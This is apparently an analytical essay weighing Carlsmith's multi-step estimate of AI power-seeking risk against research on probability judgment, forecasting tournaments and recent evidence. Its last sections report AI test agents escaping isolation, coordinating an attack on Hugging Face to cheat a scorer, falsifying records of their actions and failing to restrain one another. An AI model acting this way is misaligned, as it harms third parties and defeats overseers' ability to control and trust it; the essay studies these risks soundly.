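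A reader can also count the same doubt too many times. A 20% doubt about the hypothesis justifies cutting the estimate by only about a fifth, because the hypothesis is one cause shared by all three credences. Multiplying each credence by 0.8 would cut the estimate almost in half. The credences in high-impact failures and disempowerment are already conditional on alignment being difficult, and if it is difficult, the hypothesis is probably true.

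One remedy, based on Carlsmith's own advice about shared causes, is to make the hypothesis a separate premise. Readers could then see how much of the estimate depends on it, and would need to state their doubts about it only once.

### Whether there was any certainty to lose

A valid argument makes its conclusion certain only if its premises are certain. When they aren't, the conclusion's uncertainty can reach but not exceed the sum of theirs, as with the argument about the chess-playing machine. Suppes first established this rule in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the philosopher Ernest Adams used it to study uncertain premises.

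Bostrom's argument had four premises, about the first superintelligence's strategic advantage, its goals, its reasons to acquire resources, and our dependence on those resources. Suppose we replace every "may" and "could" with "will", and strengthen the premises until they imply human extinction. Someone who gives each premise a credence of 90% has an uncertainty of 10% about each, or 40% in total, so the argument guarantees only that their credence in the conclusion should be at least 60%.

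Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each of the four premises is false in ten of them. In the worst case these are four different groups of ten, so all the premises are true in only 60 futures. If the premises are independent, they are all true in about 66. If they are all false in the same ten futures, they are all true in the other 90. The argument is valid in each of these cases, so its validity guarantees the conclusion in only 60 futures. With 75% credence in each premise, that guaranteed minimum would fall to zero.

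A conclusion can be more probable than all its premises taken together if it doesn't need every one of them to be true. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. It seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 of the 1,000 are Democrats, because this doesn't depend on any one answer. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are, because a single wrong answer could make this false.

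The same thing happens on a smaller scale with three claims that each have a credence of 90%. A conclusion that needs all three to be true is guaranteed a credence of only 70%, but one that needs any two of them is guaranteed 85%. If the claims are independent, the second conclusion has a credence of about 97%.

The case for instrumental convergence has some of this strength, because an AI might seek power to survive, gain resources or protect its goals, and any one of these motives could be enough. But the motives aren't independent, since an AI that didn't plan ahead would probably have none of them.

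Carlsmith's six credences have uncertainties of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. These add up to 215%, so Adams's rule guarantees nothing about the conclusion. If the credences were about separate claims and we didn't know how they were connected, the chance that all six claims were true could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

Carlsmith's credences multiply to a definite answer of 5.1% only because each one after the first is conditional on the earlier premises. Adams and Levine left conditional claims out of their study, but they noted that for such claims one can multiply probabilities instead of adding uncertainties. Carlsmith's result therefore depends on his judgment of what would happen at each stage if the earlier premises were true, and he cannot check that judgment with any rule of logic.

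No one was entitled to be certain of the older argument's conclusion, because that required being certain of its premises, including the ones about what sort of goals a machine would have. So Carlsmith didn't give up any justified certainty by treating power-seeking as an empirical premise.

### What Carlsmith gains

Carlsmith's approach makes it easier to find out where people disagree, as the comparison of Kokotajlo's credences with Garfinkel's showed. It also lets people accept part of an argument, by lowering their credence in a premise they doubt and keeping the rest. A deduction, by contrast, gives them no reason to believe its conclusion once they reject one of its premises.

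In a 2020 interview, Garfinkel compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. A reader who notices these problems shouldn't regard the theorem as proved, but shouldn't conclude that it is false either, because somebody may be able to repair the proof. Garfinkel had found Bostrom's book convincing when he first read it. By the time of the interview, his credence in an existential catastrophe from an AI accident had fallen roughly tenfold, but he still supported more work on AI safety.

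Carlsmith's argument can also survive the discovery that AI systems don't maximize utility, which would weaken Omohundro's argument. Carlsmith needs only a rougher prediction. If a system would pursue bad objectives in some situation, and can recognize that power would help it achieve them, we should expect it to seek power.

Carlsmith worries that even this may assume too much. People could use "planning" in a weak sense when they argue that AI systems will plan, and in a stronger sense when they predict that these systems will seek power. A satnav, for example, plans a route but doesn't try to gain control of the roads. Carlsmith also told Soares that ideas about utility maximization were probably "sneaking in" to his report in places.

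He sketches a version that avoids words like "planning" and "objective". Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complicated situations. If power would bring about that outcome in a new situation, and we expect the system's behaviour to carry over, we should expect it to seek power there. But we would have less reason to expect this if its trainers had selected it for producing the outcome without visible power-seeking. What training does is just as hard to determine in this version.

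### Had the arguments already shifted?

Some people thought the case for AI risk had already changed before Carlsmith wrote his report. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe was likely depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without a jump, one AI would be unlikely to become far more powerful than all the others. People could also learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, and might catch some of those systems trying to deceive their trainers.

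Later writers dropped this assumption. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misaligned AI systems could gradually make human values less important even if progress was smooth. Others worried more about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski thought these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

The change from assuming a sudden jump to assuming gradual progress is separate from the change from deriving power-seeking to estimating its probability, since either kind of argument could include a sudden jump as a premise. But the two changes are connected. If a single AI suddenly becomes unstoppable, it matters little how people would respond to the first accidents. If progress is gradual, their response could decide the outcome, so we need to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Carlsmith does this in his premises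 about high-impact failures and disempowerment.

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had already argued for more scepticism. Two years later, he told Lempel and colleagues that he disagreed with much of the most detailed writing on AI risk, while the arguments he found more plausible were often made only in a few blog posts. He wouldn't have felt comfortable asking people to donate millions of dollars or change careers on the basis of those posts. Carlsmith's report came out nine months after the interview and gave the case much more of the detail Garfinkel had asked for. He still had doubts, and the credences he gave as a reviewer implied a risk of only 0.4%.

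Carlsmith accepts that some people's arguments have shifted, but he says the basic idea has stayed "pretty constant" for him and various others he knows. The idea is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have default incentives to disempower humans. He doesn't think this ever depended on a sudden jump. Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* prompted a similar suggestion that readers may have misinterpreted the early arguments, or that proponents may have stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others. On this view, later versions changed only the emphasis.

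Carlsmith is probably right that the basic idea stayed the same. But the idea is only that AI systems "might" have these incentives, which is compatible with a risk of 1% or 90%. People can therefore agree on it for decades while completely changing their minds about how worried to be.

### A weaker claim, a different one, or the old one?

Carlsmith's hypothesis about power-seeking is mostly Omohundro's older claim with the uncertainty made explicit. Both claims allow exceptions. Omohundro said that the drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and Carlsmith says that we should expect power-seeking "by default". Carlsmith limits his claim to systems with problematic objectives, but Omohundro's chess robot would count as one, because its designers presumably don't want it to steal. The main difference is that Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that ordinary training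 will produce an exception.

Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking to catastrophe differs from Bostrom's. Someone who finds a sudden jump or a single dominant AI implausible could still accept all six of Carlsmith's premises.

Carlsmith's conclusion is much weaker than Bostrom's claim about the default outcome, but this is because of the credences Carlsmith chose. Soares got 77% from the short version of the same argument because he thought each premise was very likely.

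## What experiments show about judging compound events

Yudkowsky and Soares think people give Carlsmith's later premises too little credence, and other critics think people give some premises far too much. Both are claims about how people judge probabilities. Psychologists have tested similar claims on students, doctors and car mechanics, usually with questions about marbles, illnesses or breakdowns, where mistakes are easier to identify.

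### Events that need several things to happen

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of them:

- You draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (50%).
- You draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting it back each time (48%).
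- You draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red (52%).

Most people preferred seven in a row over the single draw, and the single draw over at least one in seven, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the number they are given, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough.

These bets differ by only two percentage points, so they show the direction of the error but not its size. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) measured the size. Volunteers recruited through a student newspaper saw sets of three spinners, each partly black, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black.

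| Chance for each spinner | True chance for all three | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% |

The chance that three events all happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Only 22% of the volunteers followed this rule for all 12 sets of spinners, and 27% broke it at least ten times. Even those who nearly always followed it estimated the 0.2% chance at about 2%.

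Offering an imaginary $100 prize or describing the spinners as turning one after another made little difference to the answers Fischhoff got. He got similar answers when the spinners stood for the chances that a landfill would leak, that you would be exposed to the chemicals, and that you would then fall ill. When he asked people to colour in blank spinners to give a 12.5% chance of winning, they made each one about 20% black, which gives a chance of only 0.8%.

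People made the opposite mistake when judging whether at least one of several events would happen: they underestimated the chance. After estimating the chance that each of 12 spinners would stop in the black, they put the chance that at least one would at 67% on average, although their individual estimates implied 99.6%.

If an AI takeover requires many steps, people who judge it as a whole will probably overestimate its probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps should correct this. But if survival requires many things to go right, as Soares believes, people will overestimate the probability of survival instead. The experiments can't show which description of the future is better.

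Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that people are too optimistic about plans, in which every stage has to succeed, and underestimate how often complex systems such as nuclear reactors fail, since one broken part can be enough. Developing AI safely looks like a plan with many stages, but so does an AI's attempt to take over the world.

### Why details can make a story more convincing

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction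 fallacy.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. To rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% of another group chose the feminist bank teller. The wording may therefore explain some of the original result, but it doesn't explain all of it.

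Experts make the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors descriptions of patients and lists of symptoms to rank by probability. When both options were on the same list, an average of 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. Training in statistics helped when the two statements about Linda were easy to compare. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% committed the fallacy.

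The conjunction fallacy also affects forecasts. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won Wimbledon five times, 93 people ranked how likely various outcomes were if he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. They probably found a comeback easier to believe because it suited such a strong player.

So a story in which an AI pretends to be harmless, copies itself and then seizes power may seem more likely than the plain claim that an AI will seize power. Multiplying credences prevents this mistake, because the product can't be higher than any of them. It doesn't help if a vivid story has already led someone to give a premise too much credence.

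### How well people judge the parts

Multiplying improves an estimate only if people can judge the parts well enough. People judged Fischhoff's single spinners fairly accurately, except that they overestimated the smallest chances, so multiplying their estimates would have worked much better than guessing the combined chance for all three. But they could see how much of each spinner was black, and no spinner affected another. Forecasters can't see the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises in this way, and the premises can affect one another.

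Soares worried that people who try to sound reasonable will choose credences near 50%. Tversky and Kahneman described some evidence for this in their 1973 paper. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For some quantities, people named a figure they were 90% sure was too high, and for others a figure they were 90% sure was too low. A second group saw the median figures and gave the odds that each was too high or too low. If the second group had agreed with the first, it would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%.

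When Tversky and Kahneman checked the true values, they found that the first group had been too confident and the second not confident enough, so the right credence was between 75% and 90%. Suppose it was 85%. If a forecaster gives 75% to six premises that should each get 85%, the product is 18% instead of 38%.

The same habit would raise a credence from the correct 15% to 25%. If five premises deserve 85% and one deserves 15%, the correct product is 6.7% and the forecaster's is 5.9%, so the errors almost cancel out.

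Whether people raise the later credences enough is a separate question. In a 2009 experiment, psychologists showed people brief scenes made up of shapes and asked them to estimate various probabilities, including conditional ones. The psychologists also calculated conditional probabilities from people's other answers, dividing the chance that two things were both true by the chance that one of them was. People's direct estimates were closer to the truth than the calculated ones.

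This is mildly encouraging for Carlsmith, who also estimated conditional credences directly. But the participants only had to think about shapes they had just seen, not imagine a world in which four surprising things had already happened, which Yudkowsky and Kaufman both consider very difficult.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a fault tree for a car that won't start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 such cars and estimated how many had each problem.

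Other mechanics saw a tree with three of the branches missing. They should have put all the cars from those branches under "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who know more about a subject account better for missing branches, but still not fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations and concluded mainly that people underrate causes that don't easily come to mind. Unclear categories made the problem worse.

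Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that his premises don't cover. If he underestimates missing routes as much as the mechanics did, he should allow perhaps two to four points. The difference would matter for an estimate of 5%, though a result about cars is weak evidence about AI.

Estimates that start from survival have the same weakness. Cappelen and colleagues described four ways humanity might survive, and Dung objected that there could be others. If people underrate whatever a list leaves out, an incomplete list of routes to catastrophe will tend to make them underrate the risk, and an incomplete list of ways to survive will tend to make them overrate it.

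### Spelling out the possibilities

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" already covers traffic accidents, drowning and all other fatal accidents, but people usually think an event is more likely when its description lists the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler call listing them "unpacking". Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

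Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". For the others, the list also included appendicitis and two more illnesses. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Doctors with the long list gave the three extra illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

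In another of their experiments, each of 52 doctors judged one possible outcome for a man who had just had a heart attack:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, but the average estimates add up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the rates in published medical research. Splitting the future into parts and adding up the estimates would have made the doctors less accurate here, whereas multiplying would have made the volunteers more accurate about three spinners.

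When medical students judged only whether the same man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, their average probabilities for the two outcomes added up to 99%. So the doctors weren't simply overrating whatever they were asked about. The problem appeared when people compared one specific possibility with several unnamed ones. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing possibilities described in similar detail.

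The order in which people consider possibilities may also matter. Researchers gave 32 experienced search planners an invented case of a missing person. Planners who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than planners who first considered ways the person could still be inside.

This suggests that listing many routes to an AI catastrophe will make it seem more likely, and listing many ways to prevent it will make it seem less likely. Someone who wanted a fair estimate could write both lists in similar detail before assigning any probabilities.

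But unpacking an event into examples doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that typical examples had no effect, while unusual ones made the event seem less likely. People asked about death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", for instance, may think about those three and forget heart disease. A list of strange ways AI might kill everyone could similarly make the danger seem less likely.

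In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) describe six studies in which extra detail often lowered people's probability estimates, especially when the details were already easy to think of. They argue that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A reader who has thought about AI risk for years might therefore react differently to Carlsmith's premises from one who has never considered them.

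People can also give too little probability to every possibility. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found cases where the probabilities of all the possibilities added up to less than 100%. In one, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged how likely the reverse was. Most people know little about either liquid's freezing point, so they may find little reason to believe whichever claim they are asked about. The same could happen with some of Carlsmith's premises. Readers can check by separately estimating the probability that a premise is true and the probability that it is false, and seeing whether the two add up to 100%.

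All this research on unpacking is about lists of alternatives, any one of which would be enough for the event to happen, whereas Carlsmith's premises all have to be true. The research therefore supports Yudkowsky's charge of a multiple-stage fallacy only indirectly.

### Studies of AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Participants read, argued and revised their forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

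The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't due to a simple misunderstanding.

The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in about 2045. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a major fall in population, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

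The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, even though each extra step gives an argument another way to fail. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. A reader who commented on the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group's account of its position began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The sceptics left this claim out when they summarized the concerned group's view. The two groups may therefore have disagreed partly about whether it was extinction or avoiding extinction that required many steps.

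The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an organization that tests AI systems would find a system with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

In a related project, the institute uses forecasts from AI experts to build conditional trees, choosing questions whose answers would reveal the most about the risk. Suppose an expert thinks there is a one in six chance that testers will find such a system by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if they do and 4% if they don't, so her overall estimate is 5%. A tree like this includes the risk that remains when a step doesn't happen, which Carlsmith's product leaves out.

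In an earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the institute collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. In another survey the superforecasters put it at about 0.2%, but raised this to 1% when asked to assume an earlier step, that someone would build AGI or a similarly transformative AI by 2070. If they thought AI could cause extinction only if that happened, the increase would be about right for someone who gave it a 23% chance of happening, and too small for someone who gave it a lower chance.

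The way a question is asked can matter much more than this. When the institute surveyed the public about the risk of extinction, the median was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. One version asked for a percentage and the other for odds, and they gave different examples of probabilities, so either change could have caused the gap. Experienced forecasters would probably be harder to influence, but it would be surprising if the wording didn't affect them at all.

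Numbers people have already seen could also influence their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. The tournament's reading material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. If these forecasts influenced the superforecasters, their own estimate was still much lower.

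None of these studies asked people for six conditional credences in a row about something that had never happened and then checked whether the product was accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't measure how strongly its participants thought the events in its AI questions were connected, so it couldn't tell how they would react if several happened together.

Nobody could check an estimate of the probability of AI takeover in time for the answer to be useful, but researchers could test the method of multiplying step probabilities on elections, court cases or product launches. They could ask some forecasters for the overall probability and others for the probability of each step, then multiply the second group's answers. If the results were consistently too low, that would be much better evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy than experiments with marbles or spinners.

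## How published multi-step estimates have fared against events

### Silver's six stages

The method has already been tested publicly in one election. In August 2015, Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, and multiplied these chances. The first four stages covered the campaign up to about March 2016. In the last two, Trump had to collect enough delegates and then win at the party's convention.

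Nate Silver estimated Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by multiplying six stages, each at 50%. Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed the first four when Yudkowsky criticized the estimate, so the remaining two implied a 25% chance. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 74%. To match them, Silver would have needed about 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. Yudkowsky pointed out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without the markets.

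The 74% is better evidence against Silver's credences than the final result is, because it doesn't depend on who won. But the comparison is slightly unfair to him. In August he had to consider every way Trump might get through four stages, including narrowly, whereas bettors in March knew how he had done it.

Silver later raised his 2% estimate to 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted, according to his own list, which appears in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). In May 2016 he admitted to "a big mistake", which was making his early forecasts without a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), an online discussion of his article, quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Giving Trump 71%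 at each stage instead of 50% would have produced 12.5%.

Silver might have gone wrong by multiplying or by ignoring the polls. Wang (2016) took the second view in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. He agreed that the lack of a real model was a problem, but said clear signs had pointed towards Trump for a long time. Someone who ignored those signs could have reached 2% with a single guess.

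Trump's victory also doesn't establish which estimate was right. It favours 12.5% over 2% by about six to one, but it favours 50% over both. An event with a 2% chance should happen about one time in 50, so if forecasters had applied six 50% stages to 50 outsiders and only Trump had won, the method would have been right on average. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's site compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier Republican hopefuls. A low estimate would have worked well for either of them. Yudkowsky chose his example after it had begun to go wrong, and people don't write about the multiple-stage fallacy when an outsider loses.

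### Ten steps to transformative AGI

One question in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest was how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 2043, meaning roughly AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The judges' credences ranged from about 10% to 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%.

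| Step | Credence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Far advanced for work on computers, open for the rest |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Looks true of mathematics and programming, open elsewhere |
| Doing a person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Probably true of some tasks, open for most |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Open |
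| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Open, but easier to finance than in 2023 |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Open |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | Open |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Open |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Open |

Each credence assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Events have made the first two credences look too low, but they haven't refuted the estimate, because no step has failed and none has been completed for "nearly all" valuable work.

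Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that no one knew how to build the algorithms, although progress was promising. Three years later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of AI agents by METR, which evaluates AI systems. On a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software, public models completed half of those that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the equivalent figure was about one hour. In September 2026, AI also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

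The second step concerned learning. People take years to acquire many skills, partly because they learn by trial and error, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI might need new ways to shorten this process. AI has improved quickly at mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, records that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. But a computer can check a sum instantly, while finding out whether a new manager has improved a factory takes time.

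The 16% for cost matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. An AGI that needed as much computation as a brain would therefore still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They thought an AGI could easily need 10,000 times more or less computation than a brain, so a cheap AGI was possible but unlikely.

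By July 2026, according to Todd, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $100 billion a year. They probably wouldn't do this if AI usually cost more than a person for the same work, although companies can sell below cost. The sales are little evidence about work that AI can't yet do. They also weaken one reason for the 46% estimate for chips and power, that investors might not risk enormous sums on an uncertain return.

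Treating the first two steps as certain and keeping the other credences raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.7%. Treating the cost step as certain too raises it to 10.4%. So most of the gap between the least optimistic judge's estimate and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders comes from three steps about technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have set their credences in those steps too low even if they had multiplied perfectly.

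They expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They admitted that any framework with ten steps is "almost fated to produce low odds", and invited readers to put in their own numbers. Reaching 10% would take an average of about 79% per step. They also explained how they had adjusted each estimate for the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours, but would also face more danger of war, because a country like Russia might attack if it saw its economy and army becoming obsolete. The adjustments go in both directions, which suggests that they did condition each step on the earlier ones.

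Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have missed a connection between the steps. Their last five credences multiply to 38%, which means a 62% chance that regulation, AI, war, disease or depression will derail progress in the 20 years to 2043. If the technology were ready after seven years instead, these events would have less time to happen. The chance of avoiding them all would rise from 38% to 71% if the danger were spread evenly over the period. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the danger to grow as AGI approaches, which would reduce this effect, and it would be harder to build enough robots and factories in seven years. But a forecaster who learns that the first steps are going quickly should still reconsider the credences for the last ones.

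"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the probability of transformative AGI by that year at 0.4%, which isn't an estimate of the risk from AI. The paper points out that a superintelligence might threaten humanity through one exceptional act, in which case its hourly cost wouldn't matter. The APS systems in Carlsmith's argument don't need cheap robots either. A reader could therefore accept all ten of the paper's credences and still give Carlsmith's feasibility premise 90%.

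### Carlsmith's first two premises

Carlsmith gave his feasibility premise a probability of 65%. AI now meets the first part of his definition of an APS system, advanced capability. Scientific research is one of the tasks that count toward this part, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

The clearest evidence about planning and strategic awareness comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,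 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that divided projects into parts, assigned the parts to one another and kept the projects going for days.

These agents understood that access to more computers would help them, and they used that understanding in their plans. Their picture of the world had gaps, such as a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score the test. Carlsmith asks only for "reasonable accuracy", but he means accuracy about power over people and the real world, and these agents mostly thought about computers. Somebody could reasonably say that APS systems don't quite exist yet, but it is much harder to argue that there is a 35% chance nobody will be able to build one in the next 44 years.

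In 2025 a critic complained online that Carlsmith had allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, which seemed absurd when several companies were already trying. Others replied that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, not for whether anyone would try, and that APS systems have to meet a stricter definition than "agentic AI". The critic accepted the correction.

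The participants then argued about what "strong" meant. One gave a probability of 90%, and later perhaps 95%, because some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time people could build APS systems. Another offered to bet against such a low figure and suggested that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive, but the first had a much larger sum in mind. Both probably agreed that people would already pay over $50 billion for a powerful APS system, so their disagreement was at least as much about wording as about facts.

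That participant also thought Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. This is a fair objection to treating the product of his probabilities as the total risk, but it would apply equally if Carlsmith had said 99%.

The $100 billion a year going to two companies makes the incentives hard to doubt, though some of that money pays for chatbots that do little planning. If we take both premises as true and keep Carlsmith's other four credences, the product is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or 9.9%, compared with his original 5.1%.

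This is close to the "more than 10%" that Carlsmith gave in May 2022, still his most recent figure for this argument. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since he raised his estimate long before most of this evidence existed. Updating the 2022 figure could count the same change twice, because he may already have raised his credences in the first two premises to reach it. When he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Carlsmith gave no new breakdown, but wrote that he was "substantially more worried" about misalignment than is typical at Anthropic.

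### Whether the later credences should move

Two of the later credences should probably rise just because the technology has come early. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty had to cover futures in which APS systems arrived in 2030 and others in which they arrived in 2065. If they are arriving now, people have had less time to learn how to align them than they would have had in the later futures, and there are more years before 2070 in which a high-impact failure could occur.

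The attack on Hugging Face is a further reason to raise the credence in alignment difficulty. OpenAI's agents thought of gaining power, whereas Carlsmith had wondered whether training might produce a planner that never thinks of it, like his imaginary AI in charge of an electricity grid. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined the attack even though they recognized it as unethical and outside their instructions. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents broke into the company's computers mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat.

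This is far from wanting to rule the world. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw to fool an automatic scorer and not people, though this sounds like the beginning of Bostrom's treacherous turn. The falsified entries were small experiments. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. They relied on AI to read most of the material, and warn that it made mistakes.

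Carlsmith's premise is about systems that look attractive to deploy, but about 95% of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest came from a model that was already on sale, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. Developers can train later models not to behave like this. Good behaviour in new tests would then be a reason to lower the credence again, but a weak one if the models could tell they were being tested.

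AI systems have not yet done anything like a trillion dollars of damage, but this is almost no evidence about the premise on high-impact failures, which covers the whole period to 2070. If the 65% chance of such a failure is spread evenly over 44 years, a year without one should lower it only to about 64%. If AI systems become much more capable and people give them control of much more, the risk should be greater in later years, and a first year without a failure would be even weaker evidence.

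Disempowerment is harder to judge, because the same incident provides evidence in both directions. Aschenbrenner had argued that AIs would keep one another in check, and Carlsmith found it reassuring that they wouldn't necessarily take the same side. But during the attack, over 90% of the agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Nearly all of them were copies of one model working on the same problem, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. Rival AIs from different companies might have less in common. Even so, the attack is a clear example of AIs failing to restrain one another.

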